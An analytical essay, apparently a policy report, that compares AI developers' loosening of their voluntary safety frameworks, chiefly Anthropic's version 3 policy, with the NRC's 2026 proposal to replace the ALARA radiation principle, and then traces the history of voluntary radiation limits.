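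One way to discourage relaxing is a competitor clause, in which A promises to copy whatever B does. If B knows this, it can no longer expect to keep the 8 it gets by relaxing alone. Compared with holding, B gains 2 in the round when it first relaxes and loses 2 in every round after A follows. Holding soon gives B a higher total, as long as both firms expect to keep playing. The clause gives much less protection if the firms can't observe each other's safeguards, or if an early lead is so valuable that later rounds hardly matter.

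The example leaves out the harm that a relaxed safeguard may do to everyone else, because its payoffs count only what happens to the firms. There are also more than two real developers, and they differ in wealth, technical position and values. Some safeguards pay for themselves by preventing expensive incidents. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's version 3, doubts that the dilemma describes the industry, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would welcome another firm's pause as an opportunity. If B values mutual relaxation at 7 and mutual restraint at 6, A cannot persuade B to keep its safeguards by offering to do the same.

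Competition could explain which promises Anthropic dropped. The company kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had already built, at what it calls a reasonable cost, but dropped promises that might have stopped it from training new models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". An AI developer also cannot pass the cost of a delay on to captive customers, as a monopoly utility could pass on the cost of radiation equipment.

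Yet competition explains some revisions poorly. Microsoft could have gained little on its rivals by reviewing its framework once a year instead of twice, and Naver, which also weakened most of the commitments it changed, is not one of the leading developers. Rivalry had at first raised standards, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Anthropic later dropped its promise because of what it expected rivals to do. It writes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

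### The case for version 3

Anthropic had hoped it would be clear when a model crossed a capability threshold. The company would then add safeguards, publish its evidence and use that evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

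Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake for the original plan to rely on one line that a model would cross early enough for a company to prevent serious harm, but late enough for the danger to convince other people. A company that paused at the first sign of danger might have no evidence that would convince anyone else. He expects that in the political climate of 2026 it would have looked alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

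Some of the safeguards for more capable models were also beyond what one company could build. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect them against states that soon without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting their use so tightly that it amounted to a pause.

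A company that pauses by itself might not reduce the overall danger. If a careful company stops and others continue, developers with weaker protections will still build powerful models. The careful company also loses some of its influence over the industry and governments, and access to the most advanced systems, which it needs for safety research. On this view, a promise to keep Anthropic's own risk low could leave everyone less safe.

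Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new risk reports do not automatically trigger either, so Karnofsky expects them to be more candid. Anthropic says it could have avoided the problem by defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

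Karnofsky believes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic's experience gives him some support. In February 2026 the company set a nonbinding goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, nearly three months early. But Anthropic chose a goal it already had "moderate confidence" of reaching and judged the result itself, so this success shows little about how it would treat a goal that conflicted with a release.

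The appeal to ambiguity is the weakest part of the case. A conservative default is meant for unclear evidence, as with the NRC's linear no-threshold model. Anthropic's earlier policy also had such a default, which called for more safeguards when results were ambiguous, and Anthropic added them in 2025. The burden of complying was different at the higher levels. The early radiation rules were easy to meet, while Anthropic expected the next safeguards to stop its work.

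Chris Painter, of the AI testing organization METR, accepted that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models, but took this as evidence that society was unprepared for the danger. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the risk could rise gradually, with no single moment when anyone would raise the alarm.

### Whether the old policy was a promise

Many critics of version 3 object that Anthropic's staff had described the old policy as binding, and that other people relied on those descriptions. These critics don't dispute that the old policy was flawed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

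Habryka's memories of private conversations are hard to check, but some of the evidence is public. A critic complained that the first version of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment from the policy's second page. As late as 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

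Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, thinks Anthropic benefited from this impression. He argues that the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and promote voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict laws.

Anthropic's Hubinger has replied that he was describing where the lines were and never claimed that the company would not move them. His colleague Kaplan denies that the company has made a U-turn. Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies. He says he hoped they would lead to regulation, and that his own writing had always allowed for escape clauses. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky was consistent about this.

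Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3, gives the most candid reply. He says that no version explained what a "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend. But he accepts that the first version and many employees made the promises sound much firmer than they were, and that he was among those who showed poor judgment. Anthropic has also been accused of using voluntary commitments to head off regulation. Thomas answers that the aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments could write them into law.

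Few people, even among Anthropic's critics, defend keeping the old policy. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company accountable for making promises it could not keep. Williams and Freund think being honest about such limits is better than leaving in place a promise that nobody would carry out. thezvi agrees that admitting the problem early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, and proposes that Anthropic describe its plans as intentions from now on.

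This dispute bears on why the commitments loosened as well as on Anthropic's honesty. In the two-firm example, a penalty of 3 was enough to make each firm hold. The main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is the loss of trust, and thezvi argues that fear of this anger gave the old policy its force. Anthropic expected criticism and went ahead, so it evidently thought losing trust would hurt it less than keeping the promise.

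### Who can stop a revision

Anthropic's board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a revision, but the trust can appoint four of the seven directors. The founders effectively choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trust could therefore, in principle, oppose a revision by appointing directors who would vote against it.

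The founders and shareholders can also remove the trust if all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could use this power to neutralize the trustees. Requiring all seven founders to agree makes this difficult, but each held more than $20 billion of stock when Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the trust could reduce the value of that stock.

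At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them.

Anthropic need not publish a revision before the day it takes effect, so people outside the company may get no advance notice. But Thomas says that employees were discussing something like version 3 by January 2025 and could read near-final drafts for about three months before its release. They could object internally, but the policy gave them no vote.

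The policy's other checks concern compliance with its current text. Staff can report violations anonymously, the board receives quarterly summaries of these reports, and an outside reviewer examines about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. An employee could report Anthropic for breaking its promise to publish a risk report, but there would be no violation to report if the board had deleted the promise first.

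Critics can still speak out, resign, protest or refuse to do business with the company. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* describes more than 100 demonstrators outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public, including a researcher who had left in September. The demonstrators could not require the board to answer their objections, whereas the NRC must answer significant comments on a proposed rule.

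The companies could loosen their commitments so quickly because no one could veto the changes. The same freedom also let Anthropic strengthen the trust's powers and Meta add dozens of commitments in April 2026, so it doesn't explain why the companies wanted looser commitments. The explanation must include a pressure such as competition, or a belief that the old rules were wrong.

### Revisions and release dates

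If companies loosened their rules to avoid being bound by them, they would tend to do so shortly before releasing models that the old rules would have restricted. Several revisions did come shortly before an important release.

| Revision | Date | A major model that followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 22, 2024 | 7 days |
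| Anthropic 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | 52 days |
| OpenAI version 2 | April 15, 2025 | o3, April 16, 2025 | 1 day |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | 8 days |
| DeepMind 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 57 days |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 6 weeks |
| Anthropic 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 9, 2026 | 14 days |

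Three of these seven revisions came within eight days before a release. If a company released a major model every 90 days and revised its policy on random dates, about one revision in eleven would come that soon before a release. The comparison is crude, because seven cases are few and choosing the models with hindsight can make the intervals look shorter. The timing could also be innocent, since a company publishes safety tests with each new model and has good reason to finish the policy that governs those tests first.

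Three of Anthropic's revisions came when a model was near a threshold, which matters more than whether a release was near. Version 2.2 excluded more insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard, eight days before the company first applied that standard. Version 3.0 removed the lower AI research threshold just as it was getting hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it.

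Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately funded teams with expert support. The current wording, in version 3.4, requires a model to substitute for scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the threshold. It might well have crossed the earlier one, though this is uncertain because the earlier wording covered only weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while the new wording includes weapons that would do comparable harm.

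Timing alone cannot show whether competition or learning prompted these changes. A company would revise a threshold as a model approached it whether it wanted to avoid a costly safeguard or had learned from testing the model that the threshold was badly worded. Anthropic says it restructured its policy before reaching the higher levels because it did not expect to meet their requirements. According to Thomas, the discussions began a year before Opus 4.6 came out, which makes a sudden response to that model less likely. The discussions may still have been a response to the thresholds that leaders expected to reach.

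Better evidence would come from thresholds that no model was approaching, or from a company that tightened a threshold just before a release that the change would restrict. It will also be informative to see how Anthropic applies its current AI research threshold, which a doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger. A METR report described in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The threshold uses a different baseline, so Anthropic has to judge how far METR's finding counts toward it.

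### When practice went beyond the text

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model was below the weapons threshold. It had not shown that the model was above the threshold, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence either way. Its policy at the time required it to accept the burden of the safeguards on the basis of a suspicion.

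Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the same protection against dangerous requests without something like its written policy. Researchers had to build classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Engineers had to run them on every product without slowing it too much, and other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. Partners that sold access to the model had to use the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky is an adviser who worked on the policy, but his account suggests that a voluntary rule can change what a company does while the rule lasts.

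OpenAI faced a similar decision in September 2026, when it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It released the model but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The 2025 text of OpenAI's framework had called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. A restricted release can be consistent with that rule if the safeguards came first, though OpenAI decides whether they are adequate. The restricted release also let OpenAI sell the model's other capabilities, so it is only modest evidence that the company would give up a valuable product for safety.

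In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had cited version 3 among his reasons to doubt it. Amodei listed several decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favor, including aggressive filtering of biological requests and a delay in releasing Mythos. thezvi accepts that the losses were substantial but thinks other considerations had forced several of the decisions.

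When version 3 came out, thezvi predicted that Anthropic would not make a long and costly pause, and promised to admit the error publicly if it did. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November 2026 the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

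## Why are the nuclear rules being relaxed now?

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The order set a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. In section 5(b), Trump told the agency to "reconsider reliance" on LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate radiation limits", which the NRC took to mean fixed limits, with compliance depending mainly on whether doses stayed below them.

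Four years earlier, the NRC had refused petitions to abandon both LNT and ALARA. In July 2026 it proposed abandoning ALARA but keeping LNT and the main dose limits.

### From the order to the proposal

The Energy Department, which sets radiation rules for its own laboratories and weapons sites, acted before the NRC did. Two months after the order, three health physicists at Idaho National Laboratory completed a technical review for the department, *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (Bragg, Crawford and Rielly, 2025). The review started from the premise that overly conservative requirements, including those for radiation protection, add to the cost of nuclear energy. By July 2026 the department had stopped using ALARA, according to the Seattle television station KIRO 7.

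That decision can also affect commercial reactors. Under a rule the NRC finalized in October 2026, companies applying for a commercial license can reuse analysis and test data from Energy Department and Pentagon demonstration reactors (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). They must still meet the NRC's own requirements, so a company that had designed its demonstration reactor without ALARA would find it easier to get a license if the NRC dropped ALARA too.

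The NRC sent its radiation proposal to the White House on May 20, 2026, where officials reviewed it for 41 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026). The NRC released the text on July 1, published it formally on July 15 and accepted comments until August 31.

In March, NRC officials said they were on target to finish the order's rules by the November 23 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The deadline passed without a final radiation rule, which is now expected on February 17, 2027, according to the agency's September schedule, reproduced in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). More than a dozen other rules under the order were also due after the deadline, so the delay doesn't suggest that critics of the radiation rule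 had changed the NRC's mind. Opponents normally can't ask an appeals court to strike down a rule until it is final.

### What would change

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-body limit for workers | 5 rem a year | The same, but planned extensions could let a worker exceed it within a multiyear limit |
| Limit for the public | 100 millirem a year | The same, but the NRC could approve higher limits case by case |
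| Duty below the limits | ALARA | A "graded approach to dose management" |
| Annual dose from releases | 10 millirem from air emissions for many licensees; separate design objectives for power reactors | A choice between the existing figures and 25 millirem |
| Unplanned doses above the main limits | Reports based on the annual limit | An assessment of dose over five years |
| Method of calculating dose | Mostly the ICRP's 1977 system | The same, or one of several newer methods |

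Under the graded approach, an employer's duties would increase at set doses. As it does now, it would have to train workers whom it expected to receive more than 100 millirem a year, and monitor individual doses above 500 millirem, a tenth of the limit. The NRC also plans to issue guidance for doses between these steps and the limit, which would let a licensee compare the cost of measures such as extra shielding or robots with the dose they avoid, valued at $5,200 per person-rem.

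This is the same kind of cost test the NRC adopted in 1975, but with a higher dollar value for each person-rem avoided. Shielding that cost $20,000 would pass if it spared a maintenance crew at least 4 person-rem.

For doses to the public, the guidance would let operators skip cost analysis when the projected dose to an individual is below 25 millirem a year. This change is larger than it may appear, because small doses to many people can add up. For example, a plant might give its most exposed neighbor 20 millirem a year and 100,000 people in the region an average of 0.2 millirem, for a total of 20 person-rem. A filter that halved the total would be worth $52,000 a year at the NRC's price per person-rem. The operator could ignore the filter even if it cost much less, whereas the 1975 rule made reactor owners consider the dose to the whole population within 50 miles.

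The planned extensions would restore something like the averaging that the NRC ended in 1991. Licensees can already let a worker exceed the annual limit through a "planned special exposure", but the NRC calls its conditions burdensome and would instead let licensees manage doses over several years. Licensees could also apply for higher limits for visitors to a plant's grounds and for the public. People caring for patients who receive radioactive treatments could choose to accept higher doses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026).

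The higher figure for releases is the clearest numerical relaxation. The NRC calculates the added risk of fatal cancer for someone who receives the full amount every year for 70 years:

- at 10 millirem: 0.01 rem × 70 × 0.0005 per rem = 0.00035, or about 1 in 2,900
- at 25 millirem: 0.025 rem × 70 × 0.0005 per rem = 0.000875, or about 1 in 1,100

The agency considers both risks small compared with the 20 percent risk Americans already have of dying of solid cancer. If a plant's releases exceeded 25 millirem, its owner would have to consider corrective measures, but could propose a higher figure, below 100 millirem, if those measures cost too much. The Environmental Protection Agency's 25-millirem standard of 1977 would still apply, because the NRC cannot change it.

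Few existing facilities seem to need looser limits. When the EPA studied air emissions from 412 facilities licensed by the NRC or the states, most exposed nobody to more than 1 millirem a year, and none exposed anyone to more than 10. Those studies are decades old and cannot show what new kinds of reactors will release.

### Why the NRC did not adopt a safe threshold

The NRC already uses fixed limits for injuries such as skin burns, which have a known threshold. To treat cancer the same way, it would have needed a defensible threshold there too.

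The agency found no scientific consensus on a threshold below which radiation is harmless. A threshold could exist only if cells repaired radiation damage perfectly at low doses, or if a single track of radiation could not cause harm. The agency's staff had judged this unlikely in 2012. Cells have other defenses against tumors, but the staff saw no reason to think that these worked differently against tumors caused by radiation.

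Adopting a threshold might also have led to a stricter worker limit, the opposite of what the order's supporters wanted. The NRC cites the 2020 analysis, which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem. If the agency had accepted that figure and set a worker limit safely below it, the limit would have fallen to less than a fifth of the present 5 rem. Justifying a looser limit would have required a much higher threshold, which the evidence did not support.

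The NRC therefore reaffirmed the linear model as the best available basis for its rules. It wants to give less weight to the model's implication that even the smallest dose carries some risk. It says this implication has led licensees to spend too much on tiny dose reductions.

### What $9.5 million a year implies

The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry about $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and the NRC itself $704,000. If reactors received the whole of the industry's share, it would come to about $95,000 a year per gigawatt of nuclear capacity. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time generates about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year:

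$95,000 ÷ 7.9 billion = $0.000012, or about a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour

The real saving per reactor would be smaller, because hospitals, laboratories and industrial firms would receive some of the total. The estimate also covers the whole proposal, including simpler reporting, so removing ALARA accounts for only part of the saving.

Small savings now do not mean that ALARA has always been cheap, because existing plants have already paid for their shielding and filters, and the NRC would let them keep their current programs. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at large existing reactors but thinks companies designing smaller ones could move faster. The NRC says it could not quantify every saving, and a simpler design or an earlier license could be worth far more than $9.53 million. But that benefit is a forecast, and the savings the agency quantified are far too small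 to explain why nuclear power is expensive.

The same estimate shows how much additional radiation would cancel the benefit:

$9.53 million ÷ $5,200 per person-rem ≈ 1,800 person-rem a year

If the change gave 18,000 people each an extra tenth of a rem a year, the health cost, as valued by the NRC, would roughly equal the industry's savings. The NRC's $5,200 figure is in 2014 dollars, so after adjusting for inflation, somewhat less radiation would offset the savings.

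### A duty without a stopping point

The NRC mainly objects that licensees came to treat every available dose reduction as mandatory, although ALARA required only reasonable ones. An inspector can penalize a company for doing too little to reduce doses but has no reason to penalize it for doing too much, so a cautious manager keeps spending on further reductions.

The NRC values avoiding one person-rem at $5,200, and it reports that companies differ widely in how much they will pay but generally pay well above that. The agency gets its figure by multiplying the value it places on preventing a death by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, $5,200 works out to about $10 million per death prevented. A plant that spent $20,000 per person-rem would be paying about $40 million per death prevented, and that money could save more lives elsewhere.

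The NRC also objects that a vague duty allows inspectors to enforce the rules selectively or inconsistently. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant who spent three decades at the State Department, told KIRO 7 that ALARA created a "moving target" for regulation. Westinghouse made a similar complaint about "as low as practicable" in 1970. The AEC responded by proposing numerical design objectives, but it kept the duty.

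The NRC could try that solution again by attaching the $5,200 figure to ALARA, as it did with $1,000 per person-rem in 1975. It considered clarifying what ALARA meant but concluded that this would not solve the problem for long, presumably because decades-old habits would persist despite a new explanation. Yet its planned guidance uses the same kind of cost test that would have clarified ALARA. The overspending the NRC describes is a good argument for putting a price on dose reduction, but a weaker one for ending the duty to look for reductions.

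The proposal removes a vague word, but it also changes the purpose of reducing doses. Under ALARA, licensees reduce doses because each reduction lowers someone's risk, whereas the graded approach is meant to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit. The NRC now says that reducing public doses below 100 millirem is "not necessary" in itself for health and safety. But under the linear model, doses below the limit still carry risk, and a person who receives 90 millirem has nine times the added risk of one who receives 10. The NRC answers that the law requires adequate protection rather than the lowest possible risk, and that every dose within the limit meets that standard.

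Some supporters want the agency to go further. The America First Policy Institute's *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026) also asks the NRC to keep reviewing the dose limits and LNT.

### Would doses drift toward the limits?

Critics fear that without ALARA, doses will rise toward the legal limits. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told KIRO 7 that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases, particularly by weakening the standard for releases. Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive more radiation than they do now. The Environmental Protection Network, writing on behalf of former EPA staff, calls the changes "deeply flawed" in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation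 Protection Framework* (2026) and asks the NRC to redo or abandon them.

The NRC replies that companies will keep doses low for their own reasons. Work in a high-radiation area takes longer and costs more, because the employer must restrict access and do more radiation surveys. Doug True, chief nuclear officer at the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said plants would not "throw open the doors and let everything run up to the limits".

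This argument is plausible for workers at large power plants, where the company bears many of the costs of a high dose. It applies less well to the public. A plant that releases more radioactive gas does not have to restrict access to its neighbors' farms, and it saves the price of a filter while other people receive the dose. The neighbors would also find it harder to notice an increase, because a licensee whose releases stayed below 25 millirem would no longer have to send the NRC an annual report and would only have to keep its data for inspectors.

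The NRC's past reasoning also supports the critics. In 1991, it cited ALARA to explain why it saw no urgent need to lower its dose limits. It now proposes to remove ALARA and leave the main limits unchanged, though it concedes in the 2026 proposal that ALARA has generally led to low doses.

Doses may not rise, because the limits would remain in force, many companies would keep their present programs, and equipment already installed will keep working. If doses do drift upward, they will probably do so first at new facilities, whose designers have not yet paid for shielding and filters, and in jobs where employers gain little from reducing the dose.

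### Why 2026 and not 2021

The scientific case against LNT did not become much stronger between 2021 and 2026, and the NRC found no suitable replacement in either year. In its 2018 recommendations, the NCRP had seen no reason to change the main numerical limits, except possibly the limit for the lens of the eye, where it thought the danger might be greater than previously assumed.

In 2016, the NCRP recommended that the NRC lower its annual limit on the dose to workers' eyes from 15 rem to 5. The NRC declined to do so in its 2026 proposal, calling the findings preliminary and noting that 15 rem is less than half the ICRP's current 50-rad threshold for cataracts (for X-rays, a rad is about equal to a rem). That comparison is reassuring only if damage does not accumulate, since a worker who received 15 rem every year would pass 50 in less than four years.

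The politics changed more than the science. Congress created the NRC as an independent commission, which normally means a president appoints its members but does not direct its decisions. Section 5(b) of Trump's order directed the agency to reconsider a specific scientific assumption and a specific duty. A separate order, 14215, required independent agencies to submit their important rules for White House review, which is why the radiation proposal spent 41 days there. The NRC describes section 5(b) as an "opportunity" to correct the problems with ALARA, but it could have corrected them at any time, and in 2021 it defended the requirement.

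The other pressure is demand for electricity. The NRC cites the president's declaration of an energy emergency and "global competition in the development of advanced, energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" as reasons for "urgent action". The AI industry's demand for power has become part of the official case for relaxing radiation rules. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's case for loosening its own policy, in that a competitor's progress makes a cautious rule seem harder to justify.

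Some of this pressure predates Trump's return to office. The NRC also cites the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law intended to speed the deployment of nuclear technology, and licensees had already called ALARA expensive during the debate over the petitions. Their experience helps explain why the NRC chose to remove ALARA rather than some other part of its rules. But the agency knew about these complaints when it defended ALARA in 2021, so experience alone cannot explain the change. The president's order came before the agency's reversal and favored the same kind of change.

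### What slowed the change, and what did not

The scientific advisory bodies probably did the most to narrow the change. Trump had asked the NRC to consider a threshold, but without their support the agency could not find a credible basis for one. Keeping LNT also helps the agency legally, because if it had dropped LNT, *FCC v. Fox* would have required it to explain in more detail why it was contradicting its 2021 findings.

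Rulemaking procedure has delayed the change and limits what the NRC can do next. The agency has proposed to keep the main limits, so it would probably need a new proposal and another round of comments to raise them, as some supporters of the present rule might like. Public comments can also lead to modest changes. After commenters objected to the rule on reusing demonstration data, the NRC added a statement that its safety requirements still applied. In a rule on licensing hearings, it dropped plans to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to make opponents argue the merits of their objections earlier, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

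The EPA also has some influence over the proposal, because the Clean Air Act lets it leave emissions to the NRC only if it is satisfied that the NRC's rules give the public an "ample margin of safety." The NRC argues that 25 millirem would still meet this test, but the EPA decides. The EPA is a weaker check than it was in the 1970s, when the two agencies competed to announce the stricter rule, because its leaders now answer to a president who wants more reactors.

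ALARA may also survive for a time where the NRC's rule does not directly apply. National Law Review points out that it may still be in companies' license conditions, contracts and state-law obligations. Many states regulate hospitals and other users of radioactive material under agreements with the NRC, but they must keep their programs compatible with federal rules. If the NRC decides that compatibility requires them to drop ALARA too, they may have little choice. Treaty obligations leave more room for interpretation. The Convention on Nuclear Safety includes the ALARA principle, and the NRC says its graded approach satisfies that principle under another name.

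The agency's formal independence did little to slow the reversal, and several sources of outside criticism weakened while the proposal was pending. Trump's order had directed the NRC to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Commissioner Apostolakis had wanted to consult before deciding on the worker limit in 2012, to the minimum the law requires. In November 2026 the NRC moved to narrow the committee's work. Under a rule described in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would lose its power to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

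New rules for licensing hearings will also apply to cases announced from December 3, 2026. They set strict deadlines and end the requirement that NRC staff compile a file of documents for the participants. People who oppose a particular reactor will still get a hearing, but will have less time and have to find more of the evidence themselves.

The NRC has also been losing the staff who would have to judge individual requests for higher limits. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", FedScoop reports. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. Judi Greenwald, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, had warned of a risk to the industry in *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* (2026), arguing that the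 country's reputation for nuclear safety depended on the best science and a process that the public trusted.

A court could still block the rule. Under *State Farm*, the NRC will have to give good reasons for ending a duty it defended in 2021, and judges may ask why it did not keep ALARA with a fixed price per person-rem. The government lost that case, which concerned car safety, partly because it had ignored an obvious alternative. The NRC has at least discussed clarifying ALARA, so the court would probably have to decide whether the agency's short explanation for rejecting that option was good enough.

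## Have voluntary safety rules ever tightened?

ALARA, the duty the NRC now wants to drop, began as voluntary advice. In 1954 the National Committee on Radiation Protection, which had no legal power, recommended that exposure stay "at the lowest practicable level in all cases" (*Permissible Dose From External Sources of Ionizing Radiation*, National Bureau of Standards). By then the committee had lowered its limit for workers twice.

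Voluntary rules can evidently tighten, so AI developers must have had another reason to loosen theirs. Two likely reasons are that the developers were racing one another and that nobody outside the companies could enforce the rules. Older voluntary rules in radiology, nuclear power and the chemical industry help distinguish between these explanations.

### Radiologists who limited their own exposure

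Doctors who used radiation were the first people to need protection from it. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996), the German Roentgen Society cited the deaths of radiologists when it issued guidelines in 1913. British recommendations of 1915 and 1921 capped working hours and prescribed time off. The ICRP first met in 1928 and asked each country to organize its own program. Lauriston Taylor of the National Bureau of Standards then formed the American committee.

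These bodies expressed their early limits in roentgens, a measure of how strongly radiation ionizes air. For X-rays, 1 roentgen corresponds to roughly 1 rem.

| Year | Who set it | Limit for workers | Total over 50 five-day weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | International committee | 0.2 roentgen a day | 50 roentgens |
| 1936 | American committee | 0.1 roentgen a day | 25 roentgens |
| 1948 | American committee | 0.3 roentgen a week to the blood-forming organs | 15 roentgens |

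The 1936 cut was smaller than it looks. The British measured the dose on the skin, where it includes radiation scattered back from the body, while Americans measured it in air and got a lower reading for the same exposure. The committee later described the true difference between the British and American limits as "quite small".

In June 1948 a subcommittee under Gioacchino Failla decided on the second cut, which lowered the limit by a factor of about two. It had no evidence that the old limit had hurt anyone, but nobody had observed workers long enough to be sure a lifetime of exposure was safe. Experiments on mice and rats suggested a smaller safety margin than the committee had assumed. More people were working with radiation, which increased the possible genetic harm to the population, and new machines delivered larger doses deep inside the body. Failla's group treated gaps in the evidence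 as a reason for caution, whereas Anthropic in 2026 cited ambiguous evidence among its reasons for giving up fixed commitments.

The 1948 decision also set looser limits in some cases. Workers over 45 could receive twice as much as younger ones, which kept their limit about the same as before, and hands and feet could receive 1.5 roentgens a week. British and Canadian experts accepted the main recommendations in 1949, and the ICRP adopted them in 1950. The American committee did not publish its full report until 1954, though people in the field had been using the new limits for years.

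Of the committee's 21 members in 1954, eight represented radiological societies and one represented the American Medical Association. The armed services had three seats, and the AEC, the Public Health Service and the Bureau of Standards had two each. Electrical manufacturers had one, and two members were at large. Failla's subcommittee included the geneticist Hermann Muller, who had shown that X-rays cause mutations.

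The radiologists had little to gain from a lax limit because the limit protected them and their technicians. A hospital that followed a strict limit was unlikely to lose patients to a less careful one. The AEC and the armed services had more reason to want a loose limit because they made and handled nuclear weapons, but the stricter one was adopted. It was probably easy to meet, since nearly all AEC contractor employees were receiving less than 1 rem a year by the end of the 1950s. This history shows that experts without legal power may tighten a rule that burdens them little, but not what they would have done if the rule had threatened their work.

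### Utilities that inspected one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" alongside stricter regulation. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

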